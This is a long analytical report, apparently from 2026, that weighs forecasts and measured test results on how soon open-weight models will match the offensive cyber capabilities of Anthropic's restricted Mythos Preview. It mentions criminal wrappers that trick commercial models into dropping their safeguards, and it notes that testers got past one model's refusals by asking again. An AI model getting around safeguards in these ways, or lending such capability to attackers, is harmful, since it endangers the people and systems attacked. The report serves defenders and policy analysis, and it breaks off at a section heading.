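Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for the security company Corridor, gave a six-month estimate before Palo Alto Networks did. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, written on the day of the announcement, quotes him as saying that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up in bug finding. After that, he said, every ransomware actor would be able to find and weaponize bugs without leaving traces for law enforcement. His estimate covers only bug finding, but the consequences he described also depend on building exploits, where Mythos Preview had the clearer lead.

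AISI had just announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of its simulated attacks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, responded on 1 May that all frontier models, including China's, would reach that capability within approximately six months, according to Lokmat Times' *AI is changing cyber offense and defense*. In June he gave the United States a six- to nine-month lead, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports. A lead measures how far the follower is behind, so turning it into a deadline requires the same subtraction as Clinton's figure.

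In July the security vendor ThreatDown told its readers that they had six months to prepare for Mythos-class models, which it said were likely to reach criminal marketplaces in that time. Another passage of its *Cybercrime in the age of AI* says "perhaps as little as a few months". Most of the criminal AI that ThreatDown found when it studied these marketplaces was either resold access to ordinary commercial models or a wrapper that tricked such a model into dropping its safeguards. It also counted 6,644 models on the hosting site Hugging Face that were advertised as free of safeguards. These findings suggest that a capable model would go on sale to criminals quickly once it was available. The only forecast ThreatDown cites for when that will happen is Amodei's.

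The four forecasts end in early October, mid-October, early November and January. If all four people had been predicting the same event, the one speaking in July should have said it was about three months away. The events differ, and sale on criminal markets could well come last. But the estimate stayed at six months as time passed, so it may be closer to a rule of thumb than to a prediction.

Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Z.ai develops some of the strongest Chinese models, so Tang knew its plans and could help make the prediction come true. He didn't say that the model would have open weights.

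### An estimate with its working shown

Flare, which sells threat intelligence, is the only vendor here that explains how it reached its estimate. In *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* (22 May 2026), it considers it likely that an open-weight model will reach the Mythos level within six to 18 months. Flare bases this range on how far it believes open models trail the frontier, and assumes that the lag will stay the same.

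Flare makes a second estimate for attackers who have to watch their costs. It takes the cost of running a Mythos-level model and applies Epoch AI's data on how fast the price of running models falls. From this it expects a model that can carry out whole attacks at an acceptable cost 12 to 18 months after May 2026. The reasoning has a simple form. If an attack costs C₀ now, criminals will pay C₁, and the price falls by a factor r each year, then:

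wait in years = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(r)

If costs fell tenfold each year (an invented rate), an attack that is ten times too expensive would become affordable in a year, and one that is thirty times too expensive in about eighteen months. The result depends heavily on C₁, and Flare's text gives no figure for the cost criminals would accept.

Criminals with little money need both a capable model and a price they can afford, so their wait is the longer of the two, max(T_model, T_price). If there are alternative routes to the same capability, the shortest wait applies. Needing both a model and an affordable price may be why Flare's lower bound rises from six months to 12 when it includes cost, while the upper bound stays at 18. Price may matter less than Flare assumed, since GLM-5.2's attempts at The Last Ones cost $46 each, although on average they stopped well short of the end.

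### What the governments wrote

The most widely reported official warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), contains no number, but it contrasts months with years in two places. Six leaders of Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed the three-page statement on 22 June. The Five Eyes are an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

In the first, the leaders expect frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both offensive and defensive capabilities, and they add, "The timeline is not years, it is months." This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do for attackers and defenders, and it does not specify who will have the models. In the second, they warn that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", which is advice about how often an organization should revisit its plans. Neither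 sentence dates the start of AI attacks, and elsewhere in the statement the leaders write that adversaries are already using AI.

Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, kept only the point about outdated assumptions in its summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026). News headlines emphasised the timescale instead, including Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) and CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* repeated the Guardian's interpretation that models able to take down governments and businesses were only months away. The statement rules out few estimates of the window, because "months" could mean three months or 18.

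Andrew Strait of Britain's AISI said that open-source models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). If that lag holds for Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between September and November 2026, counting from Mythos Preview's announcement. AISI, which measures the lag directly, published an estimate of four to seven months in July, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025.

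The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a longer-range assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025, eleven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. The NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would give more states and non-state groups the means to break into systems. It considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 and thought skilled people would have to stay involved. In the near term, it expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, while most other groups adapted commercial and open-source models.

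This forecast concerns broad access to assistance, which is a lower bar than broad access to a model that can complete attacks alone. Unlike the later estimates, it comes with a range of probability, because the NCSC uses a British government scale that ties phrases such as "highly likely" to such ranges. When a company says three to five months, readers can't tell whether it means a 50% chance or a 95% chance, so they can't judge how much it would count against the estimate if the event came in month seven.

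### The estimates side by side

The dates in brackets count forward from the day of each estimate, except for Strait's lag, which counts from 7 April.

| Who | Date | Time given | Capability | End point | Reasoning given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | 7 May 2025 | To 2027 | AI-enabled intrusion | More state and non-state actors have it | Intelligence, industry, academic and public sources |
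| Stamos, in Platformer | 7 April 2026 | About 6 months (early October) | Finding bugs | Open-weight models catch up | None |
| Anthropic | 7 April | "Not long" | Finding and exploiting flaws | Capabilities proliferate | Rate of AI progress |
| Clark, in Washington Technology | 13 April | 12 to 18 months (April to October 2027, or later) | Same as Mythos | Chinese open-weight models have it | None |
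| Palo Alto Networks | 17 April | 6 months (mid-October) | "Deep cybersecurity capabilities" | Such models are commonplace | Private tests, with no derivation |
| Sacks, in Lokmat Times | 1 May | About 6 months (early November) | Automating cyber tasks | All frontier models, including China's, have it | A second model had finished an AISI range |
| Amodei, in PYMNTS | 5 May | 6 to 12 months (November to May 2027) | Equal to Mythos | Chinese models have it | No derivation |
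| Palo Alto Networks | 7 May | Sooner than first predicted | Frontier cyber capabilities | Attackers gain access | Private tests, with no derivation |
| Palo Alto Networks | 13 May | 3 to 5 months (mid-August to mid-October) | AI-driven exploits | They start to become the norm | Private tests, with no derivation |
| Flare | 22 May | 6 to 18 months (November to November 2027) | Mythos level | An open-weight model has it | Past lag |
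| Flare | 22 May | 12 to 18 months (May to November 2027) | Autonomous end-to-end attacks | Criminals can afford them | Past lag and falling costs |
| Anthropic | 2 June | 6 to 12 months (December to June 2027) | Mythos class | Many other AI companies have it | Long-term trend |
| Strait, in Figueiredo | 4 June | 5 to 7 months behind (September to November) | Cyber capabilities | Open-source models catch up | The institute's tests |
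| Tang, in ChinaTalk | June | By the end of 2026 | On par with Mythos | A Chinese model has it | None |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies | 22 June | "Months" | Offence and defence transformed | None | Pace of AI development |
| Clinton, in Converge Digest | 24 June | 7 to 10 months (January to April 2027) | Advanced cyber capabilities | Open-weight models have it | Current lag |
| ThreatDown | July | About 6 months (January 2027) | Mythos class | On sale in criminal markets | Amodei's forecast and a study of those markets |

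Apart from Flare's estimate of affordable attacks, only the estimates from Palo Alto Networks and ThreatDown have end points that directly involve attackers gaining or using the full capability. Most of the others concern which developers will have a model, and criminals might get it before or after those developers do.

### Estimates that share a source

The seventeen rows represent fewer than seventeen independent opinions. Five come from Anthropic and three more from a partner that was testing its model. ThreatDown's report cites Amodei, so it can't count as confirmation of his forecast. AISI's tests underlie Strait's figure, prompted Sacks's post and appear in Flare's analysis. The head of the NCSC also signed the Five Eyes statement.

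Statisticians have a simple way to show what such overlap costs. If n estimates are equally uncertain and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as informative as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nobody knows the correlation ρ between these forecasts. If it is 0.5, the formula treats the twelve estimates as equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding a hundred more of the same kind would not raise that number above 2. The cluster around six months is therefore weaker evidence for that figure than it appears.

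The estimates that draw on clearly different evidence are more useful. Strait had access to test results for existing models, Flare used past lags and prices, and Tang knew what his own company was building. Their ranges overlap in November and December 2026 if one treats AISI's lag as approximate, but Flare's range is so wide that it would overlap with almost any other estimate.

Nearly all of these forecasters also assumed that attackers would get the capability through a rival developer, usually a Chinese one, and estimated how long that developer would take to build it. If attackers got it sooner by stealing a model or misusing one already on sale, most of the forecasts would be too long for the same reason, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

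### Motives and early access

Each of Palo Alto Networks' three posts promotes Frontier AI Defense, a paid service that the company launched in the April post. A seller of defences benefits from a date close enough to alarm customers but far enough away to leave them time to buy something, and both six months and three to five months fit. ThreatDown likewise recommends types of monitoring that security vendors sell. But commercial interest doesn't determine a vendor's estimate. Flare advertised its own monitoring service in its article, yet it gave one of the longest ranges, called the immediate risk low, and told readers that most of its advice required no new tools.

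Palo Alto Networks also acted on its forecast. It scanned all its products, fixed what it found and started scanning again, which is expensive and publicly embarrassing for a security company. This suggests that its staff believed the window was short, though they could still have been wrong.

Anthropic's interests are less clear. Warnings about what rivals will soon release make its own caution look responsible, and the June post promotes Claude Security, a product for scanning code. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, mentions the common criticism that such warnings are a strange form of marketing. Some people have accused the company of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei denied this in July, writing for Anthropic that it had never advocated such a ban. However, a short window does not clearly help Anthropic's case, because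 restricting Mythos Preview achieves less if others will have the same capability in six months than if they need two years. It is therefore hard to say whether a sceptic should adjust the company's figures up or down.

Sacks, an AI investor, had a different aim. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes him as pressing for a hands-off approach so that America keeps its lead. In his May post he wanted to "demystify Mythos". He saw a short lag as a reason to restrict American models less. He and the security vendors arrived at the same six months from different positions, which is mildly reassuring, but a short window may be useful to almost everyone who discusses it in public.

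Government agencies have nothing to sell, but they are probably blamed more for failing to foresee an attack than for warning of one too early. That would encourage them to give short and vague timelines, like the one in the Five Eyes statement.

Unlike their critics, however, Anthropic and its partners had used the model. Epoch AI's later comparison supported their claims about exploit building, so they deserved more trust on that point than they got, although an outsider could reasonably suspect hype in April.

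Using Mythos Preview shows how strong it is, but the length of the window depends on how soon someone else matches it with a model that attackers can use. Palo Alto Networks gained little special knowledge of that from its tests. Anthropic knew somewhat more, since it could observe Chinese developers' attempts to copy its public models. The people building the Chinese models, and those testing them as they came out, were best placed to judge those models' progress.

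## Measured lag: how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber tests

Testers can estimate the window from results rather than opinion by measuring the capability lag, the number of months between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that performs as well on the same tests. If the lag holds steady, anyone will be able to download today's restricted capability that many months from now.

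### From test scores to months

To measure the lag, testers run open and closed models on the same tasks under the same limits. They look for the closed model whose results the open one matches, then count the time between the two releases. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. If the two perform equally well, GLM-5.2's lag is 131 days, or just over four months.

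Some people count the lag back from the open model's release, and others count it back from the current date. The second figure grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates both figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the model matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December, the lag counted from the current date had grown to 93 days, although the model's score had not changed.

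The lag at release is the more useful figure for estimating the window, because attackers gain access on the day they can download the model. It can still be shorter than the window. Suppose a restricted model reaches a dangerous level in April and a better closed model follows in June. The first open-weight model to pass the April level appears in November and matches the June model. Its lag is five months, counted from June, but defenders had seven months, counted from April. The lag equals the window only if the open model exactly matches the April level.

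### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI's July study compared two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) and GLM-5.2 (June), with a series of closed ones. AISI chose these two because each may have been the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out.

One part of the study used narrow cyber tasks, which are short, self-contained tests of a skill such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacking a web application or breaking encryption. AISI used 70 of the 96 tasks in its suite so it could include results from older models. Of these, 18 need only a technical background, such as a data analyst's. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 a practitioner with three to ten, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the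 word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on 5 February. Its results were similar to theirs at all four difficulty levels. If it had reached the same average by doing better on easy tasks and worse on hard ones, its lag on the hard ones would be longer. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

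The other part used the simulated corporate network The Last Ones. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and recorded how many steps it completed. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. It reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then it stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. An attacker might be able to fix a planning problem with a better harness, but would find it much harder to supply a missing skill.

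| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5.0 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (it fell below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 6.8 months |

AISI's summary figure of a four-to-seven-month lag fits GLM-5.2 on both tests, but it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro only on the narrow tasks. On the range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was almost seven months older and was not a frontier model in cyber tasks even when it came out. The figure is therefore best read as the lag of the best open-weight model, which is also the lag that matters for the defenders' window.

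AISI regards the range as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges and many tasks, though its other ranges gave broadly similar results. However, the range is the test that most resembles an attack, so seven months is probably the better guide to when criminals could run whole intrusions with an open model, even though that figure is less certain.

The earlier figure of 6 to 10 months came from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag seems to have narrowed since, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models.

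### What the follower costs

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so an attacker's real costs may differ.

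At those prices, somebody using DeepSeek V4-Pro can make about 45 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 independent attempts. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that misunderstands a task once will often do so again. But AISI gave the models equal numbers of tokens, while an attacker with a fixed budget can buy more tokens from the cheaper model. For attacks in which a failed attempt does the attacker no harm, such as searching downloaded code for flaws, the lag at equal cost is probably shorter than the one AISI measured.

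### The American assessment

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared the same month. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to serve. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor its setup was reducing the model's performance.

CAISI's two main cyber tests were ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. For ExploitBench, CAISI reports the share of available capabilities that a model reached. This is a less demanding measure than the number of flaws on which the model achieved full code execution.

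| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which gives a lag of four months. AISI had already found the two models similar on a different set of tasks, so the two results are fairly independent.

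CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, which also covers software engineering, science and mathematics. That is a six-month lag, so GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. A month later, Kimi K3 was further behind in cyber than overall, at least on exploits. A model's overall lag is therefore a poor guide to how far behind it is in cyber.

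The table also shows that an open-weight model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months but scored less than 40% of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench, because the leading closed models improved greatly between February and April.

### How an index merges benchmarks

Which models come out equal depends on the benchmark. GPT-5.5, for example, scored higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive but well below it on ExploitBench. To calculate a single lag from many tests, testers first have to put every model on the same scale.

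CAISI does this with item response theory, a method that examination boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty b, and the model's odds of solving the task depend on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, the simplest version is:

odds of success = 10^((θ − b)/400)

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. If its ability is 400 points higher, the odds are ten to one, or about 91%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the recorded results. The models need not have taken all the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them. This let CAISI estimate DeepSeek V4-Pro's score on CTF-Archive from a subset of the puzzles and use older benchmarks to place older models on the same scale.

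Epoch AI's indices apply the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Before combining the fifteen or so benchmarks in its cyber index, Epoch AI had to decide what counts as a perfect score on each. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run arbitrary code, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. In CyberGym, where a model must make a program crash, about 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague to work from, so Epoch AI treats 95% as a perfect score.

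Epoch AI's index includes exploit building, capture-the-flag puzzles and network attacks, but also tests of turning plain English into computer commands and writing rules to detect attackers. A model can therefore rise on the index without getting any better at exploits. The index also includes ExploitBench, which CAISI relied on, and AISI's own tasks and ranges, so Epoch AI's lag is a less independent check on the two institutes than it appears.

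### Three months, four months, six to seven

Epoch AI has published three lags, two for general ability and one for cyber. In October 2025, it measured how long the best open models took to match each score reached by the best closed models. The lag since January 2023 averaged 3.5 months, which Epoch AI reported as three months, and the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model for a while in 2024.

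By May 2026 Epoch AI's estimate of the lag was four months, but it had also changed its method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This method counts back from each day rather than from the open model's release, so it includes the wait for the next open model. The rise from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

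The measured lag depends even more on the rule for what counts as a match. Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI replaced this lenient rule with one that required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grew from four months to six.

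In October 2026, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) dates the model's release to August. Counting back from then, GLM-5.3 would be level with closed models from January or February.

GLM-5.3 can't be level with the frontier of January, because it outscores GPT-5.4, which appeared only in March. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on the cyber index, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page dates the cyber analysis to 16 October, and counting from that date makes the figures consistent.

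| Closed model | Cyber index | Released or announced | Months before 14 August | Months before 16 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 157 | 5 March | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Mythos Preview | 165 | 7 April | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 162 | 23 April | 3.7 | 5.8 |

Epoch AI was therefore describing how old the matching closed models were in October. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it lagged by 3.7 months counting from GPT-5.5, or 5.3 months counting from GPT-5.4. If the weights followed two weeks later, both figures rise by about half a month. Either way, the lag is close to AISI's four to seven months and somewhat shorter than the published number. GLM-5.3 still scores five points below Mythos Preview on this index. Mantell and Stewart add that some models' scores come from only a few tests, so a handful of new results could move a score by a few points.

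Under the strict matching rule, open models trail closed ones by six months in general, which is close to the six or seven months in cyber. The four-month general figure uses the generous rule, so it would also be wrong to compare it with the cyber figure and conclude that open models are further behind in cyber.

### What a month of lag is worth

The same lag in months means a larger capability gap when the leading models are improving faster. AISI measures that improvement with time horizons. It assigns each narrow task the time a human expert would need, based on timing people for over a third of the tasks and on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's results to calculate its time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5.

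AISI estimated in November 2025 that the leading models' time horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. The later estimate uses only a few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests models on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. A separate study of 291 cyber tasks by Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

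Lag and doubling time together give the difference in ability. If the leaders' horizon doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/D)

A follower that is L months behind has the horizon that the leaders had L months ago, H(t − L). Dividing one by the other gives

follower's horizon ÷ leader's horizon = 2^(−L/D)

A follower that lags by six months has 59% of the leader's horizon if the doubling time is eight months, and 41% if it is 4.7 months. So when the leader can complete ten-hour tasks, the follower can complete tasks of about six hours in the first case and four in the second. Lyptus Research found that open models trailed by 5.7 months, the same as its figure for the doubling time, so their horizon was half the leader's.

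| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 71% | 55% |
| 6 months | 59% | 41% |
| 7 months | 55% | 36% |
| 10 months | 42% | 23% |

The shorter lag that AISI reported does not necessarily mean that open models have moved closer to the leaders in ability. In 2025 the lag was six to 10 months. If the doubling time was then eight months, open models had 42% to 59% of the leaders' horizon. With a lag of four to seven months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, they would have 36% to 55%, which is slightly worse. On these figures, the lag would have shortened only because all the models were improving faster.

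However, AISI's 4.7-month estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so it may also be the better estimate for 2025, and the eight-month estimate may have been too slow. In that case, the open models had only 23% to 41% of the leaders' horizon in 2025 and have gained ground since. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened. It makes little difference to the defenders' window, since attackers who want a fixed capability care about the lag in months. It matters more to defenders who hope to stay ahead by using a stronger model than the attackers have.

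The formula also assumes that leading and trailing models improve along the same smooth curve. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend, and AISI doesn't know whether their results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

### Hidden models and untuned ones

All of these lags start from the day a closed model was released or announced. If the defenders' window starts when the capability first exists, they are too short, by at least several weeks for Mythos Preview. Raschka notes that private models may already have reached the scores in his comparison, and Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories don't always release their most capable model. The error is likely to be largest for dangerous capabilities, because those give a developer the strongest reason to delay release.

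An index that includes only publicly available closed models, like the one Raschka used, leaves out restricted models such as Mythos Preview. The effect can be small, since GPT-5.5, the first public model to pass GLM-5.3's cyber score, followed 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. If OpenAI had taken another six months, an index of public models would have shown GLM-5.3 in the lead while dozens of companies were already using a stronger closed model.

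Other errors make the open models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates them because it made no particular effort to adapt its methods to each one. An attacker has good reason to make that effort and can also retrain the model, whereas a customer of a closed model can retrain it only as far as the developer permits. Safeguards barely affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI asked again until it complied.

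A tight token limit can also distort the comparison. In the Lyptus Research study, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers raised its budget from two million tokens to ten million. AISI has found that recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so a low limit could hide part of the leading models' advantage and make the lag look too short. AISI checked for this by repeating the narrow tests with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

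### Training towards the test

Developers can raise a benchmark score without improving the ability it measures to the same extent, for instance by training heavily on similar problems. If developers of open-weight models do this more than developers of closed ones, public benchmarks understate the lag. Epoch AI considers this plausible because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen.

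*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap. People who run them on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and some of these companies may serve a degraded version of the model.

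CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 avoid the hosting problem and include a private benchmark, PortBench, in which the model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, on coding. GLM-5.2 was fairly close to GPT-5.5 on a well-known public coding benchmark (75% against 81%) but far behind it on PortBench (42% against 78%).

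This comparison covers software engineering, though, and nobody has published a similar one for cyber. The two main cyber benchmarks in CAISI's assessment are public. If the factor of two applied to them, GLM-5.2's four-month lag would become nearly eight months. There are two reasons to think the correction should be smaller. AISI found the same four-month lag with its own suite of tasks. Z.ai also published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2, so it had less to gain from training towards these benchmarks than towards the coding ones it advertised.

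### Tests that run out

A test can show that two models are equal only if it is hard enough to separate them. AISI's narrow suite has six tasks that would take an expert 8 to 12 hours each. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too after AISI lifted the limit.

A weaker model that also solved nearly everything would get almost the same score as Mythos Preview, so it would appear to have caught up by this method. The suite was good enough to compare GLM-5.2 with models from February, but it can't reliably show when an open model reaches the Mythos level. AISI said in the same analysis that it was building the harder tests needed for that.

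### After a jump

The largest uncertainty is whether a lag measured on past models will hold for the next one. AISI based its lag figure on GLM-5.2 matching models from February, before the spring jump in capabilities, and warned that this result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done.

Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend makes it possible to work out how much depends on this. Suppose the jump came from something that followers can copy as quickly as they copied earlier advances. Then the usual lag applies, and an open-weight model reaches the Mythos level four to seven months after April 2026, between August and November. Now suppose instead that the followers stay on the old trend. They first have to cover the seven months by which Mythos Preview was early, and only then does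 the usual lag run out:

wait = lead over the trend + usual lag = 7 + (4 to 7) = 11 to 14 months

That gives March to June 2027. Using Epoch AI's full confidence interval for the lead, 3 to 13 months, widens the second answer to between 7 and 20 months, or November 2026 to December 2027. So the same measured lag is compatible with a window of four months and with one of well over a year. Flare assumed in its forecast that the lag would stay constant, and took the first view without arguing for it.

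In July there was little evidence to choose between them. GLM-5.3 was an early sign that open-weight models had not stayed on the old trend. It scored within two points of GPT-5.5 less than five months after GPT-5.5 appeared, and GPT-5.5 was itself about three months ahead of that trend. The later evidence points the same way. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that the gap "has broadly held" since July. It compares an open-weight model from November with a closed one from June, on new ranges that AISI built after its older tests had become too easy.

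## Direct tests of whether open-weight models have reached the Mythos level

If the usual lag held, an open-weight model at the Mythos level would appear between August and November 2026. Testers could also check directly by comparing the results of each stronger Chinese model with Mythos Preview's. By December they had tested four candidates: GLM-5.2 from June, Kimi K3 from July, GLM-5.3 from August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November.

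### Bug finding and the June headlines

Claims that an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. thenote.app's *China's Z.ai claims it can match Mythos on cybersecurity* attributes the claim to the developer in its headline, but its text attributes it to "some researchers" and limits it to certain bug-finding and cybersecurity scenarios. Z.ai had published no cyber scores for the model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which cites security evaluations from Graphistry and Semgrep, compares GLM-5.2's ability to work as an agent with that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, not Mythos Preview, and puts its running cost at roughly half theirs.

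Matching Mythos Preview at finding bugs is weak evidence that a model has reached its level. If most recent models can recognise a given flaw, GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview will both recognise it, but so will many models that nobody considers dangerous. AISLE's small models had already spotted one of Anthropic's showcased flaws in April. Mythos Preview's clear lead was in building exploits, so a model has to do well there to match it.

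GLM-5.2 did not reach the Mythos level. Three weeks after its release, CAISI rated it level with Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities and far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. If GLM-5.2 was also as good as Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, it could build about a tenth as many exploits as Mythos Preview, which it had supposedly matched.

### Kimi K3 in July

A week after Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation of the model using ExploitBench and The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and reached step 17 of the attack on average. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June, scored 24% and reached step 11.

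The leading American models were much further ahead, with an average ExploitBench score of 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 scored 32% even though it did not achieve full code execution on any flaw. If all 16 capabilities count equally, that score works out to about five per flaw on average.

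But those leaders were the best models of July, and the Mythos level is lower. Mythos Preview's 57.2% on ExploitBench is well below their average, and the version AISI tested in April averaged 22 steps on the network, not 28.5. Kimi K3 still fell short of the Mythos level. It completed 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's average of 16.

The average number of steps is a better comparison than the success rate because it also takes account of how far the failed attempts got. The models look closer on success rate, with Kimi K3 finishing the network attack in one of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten. But with so few attempts, Kimi K3's one success is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

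The two institutes called their evaluation preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they could run only some tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. If Kimi K3 is poor at browser exploits but good at attacking websites, for example, the estimate is too low.

### Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3

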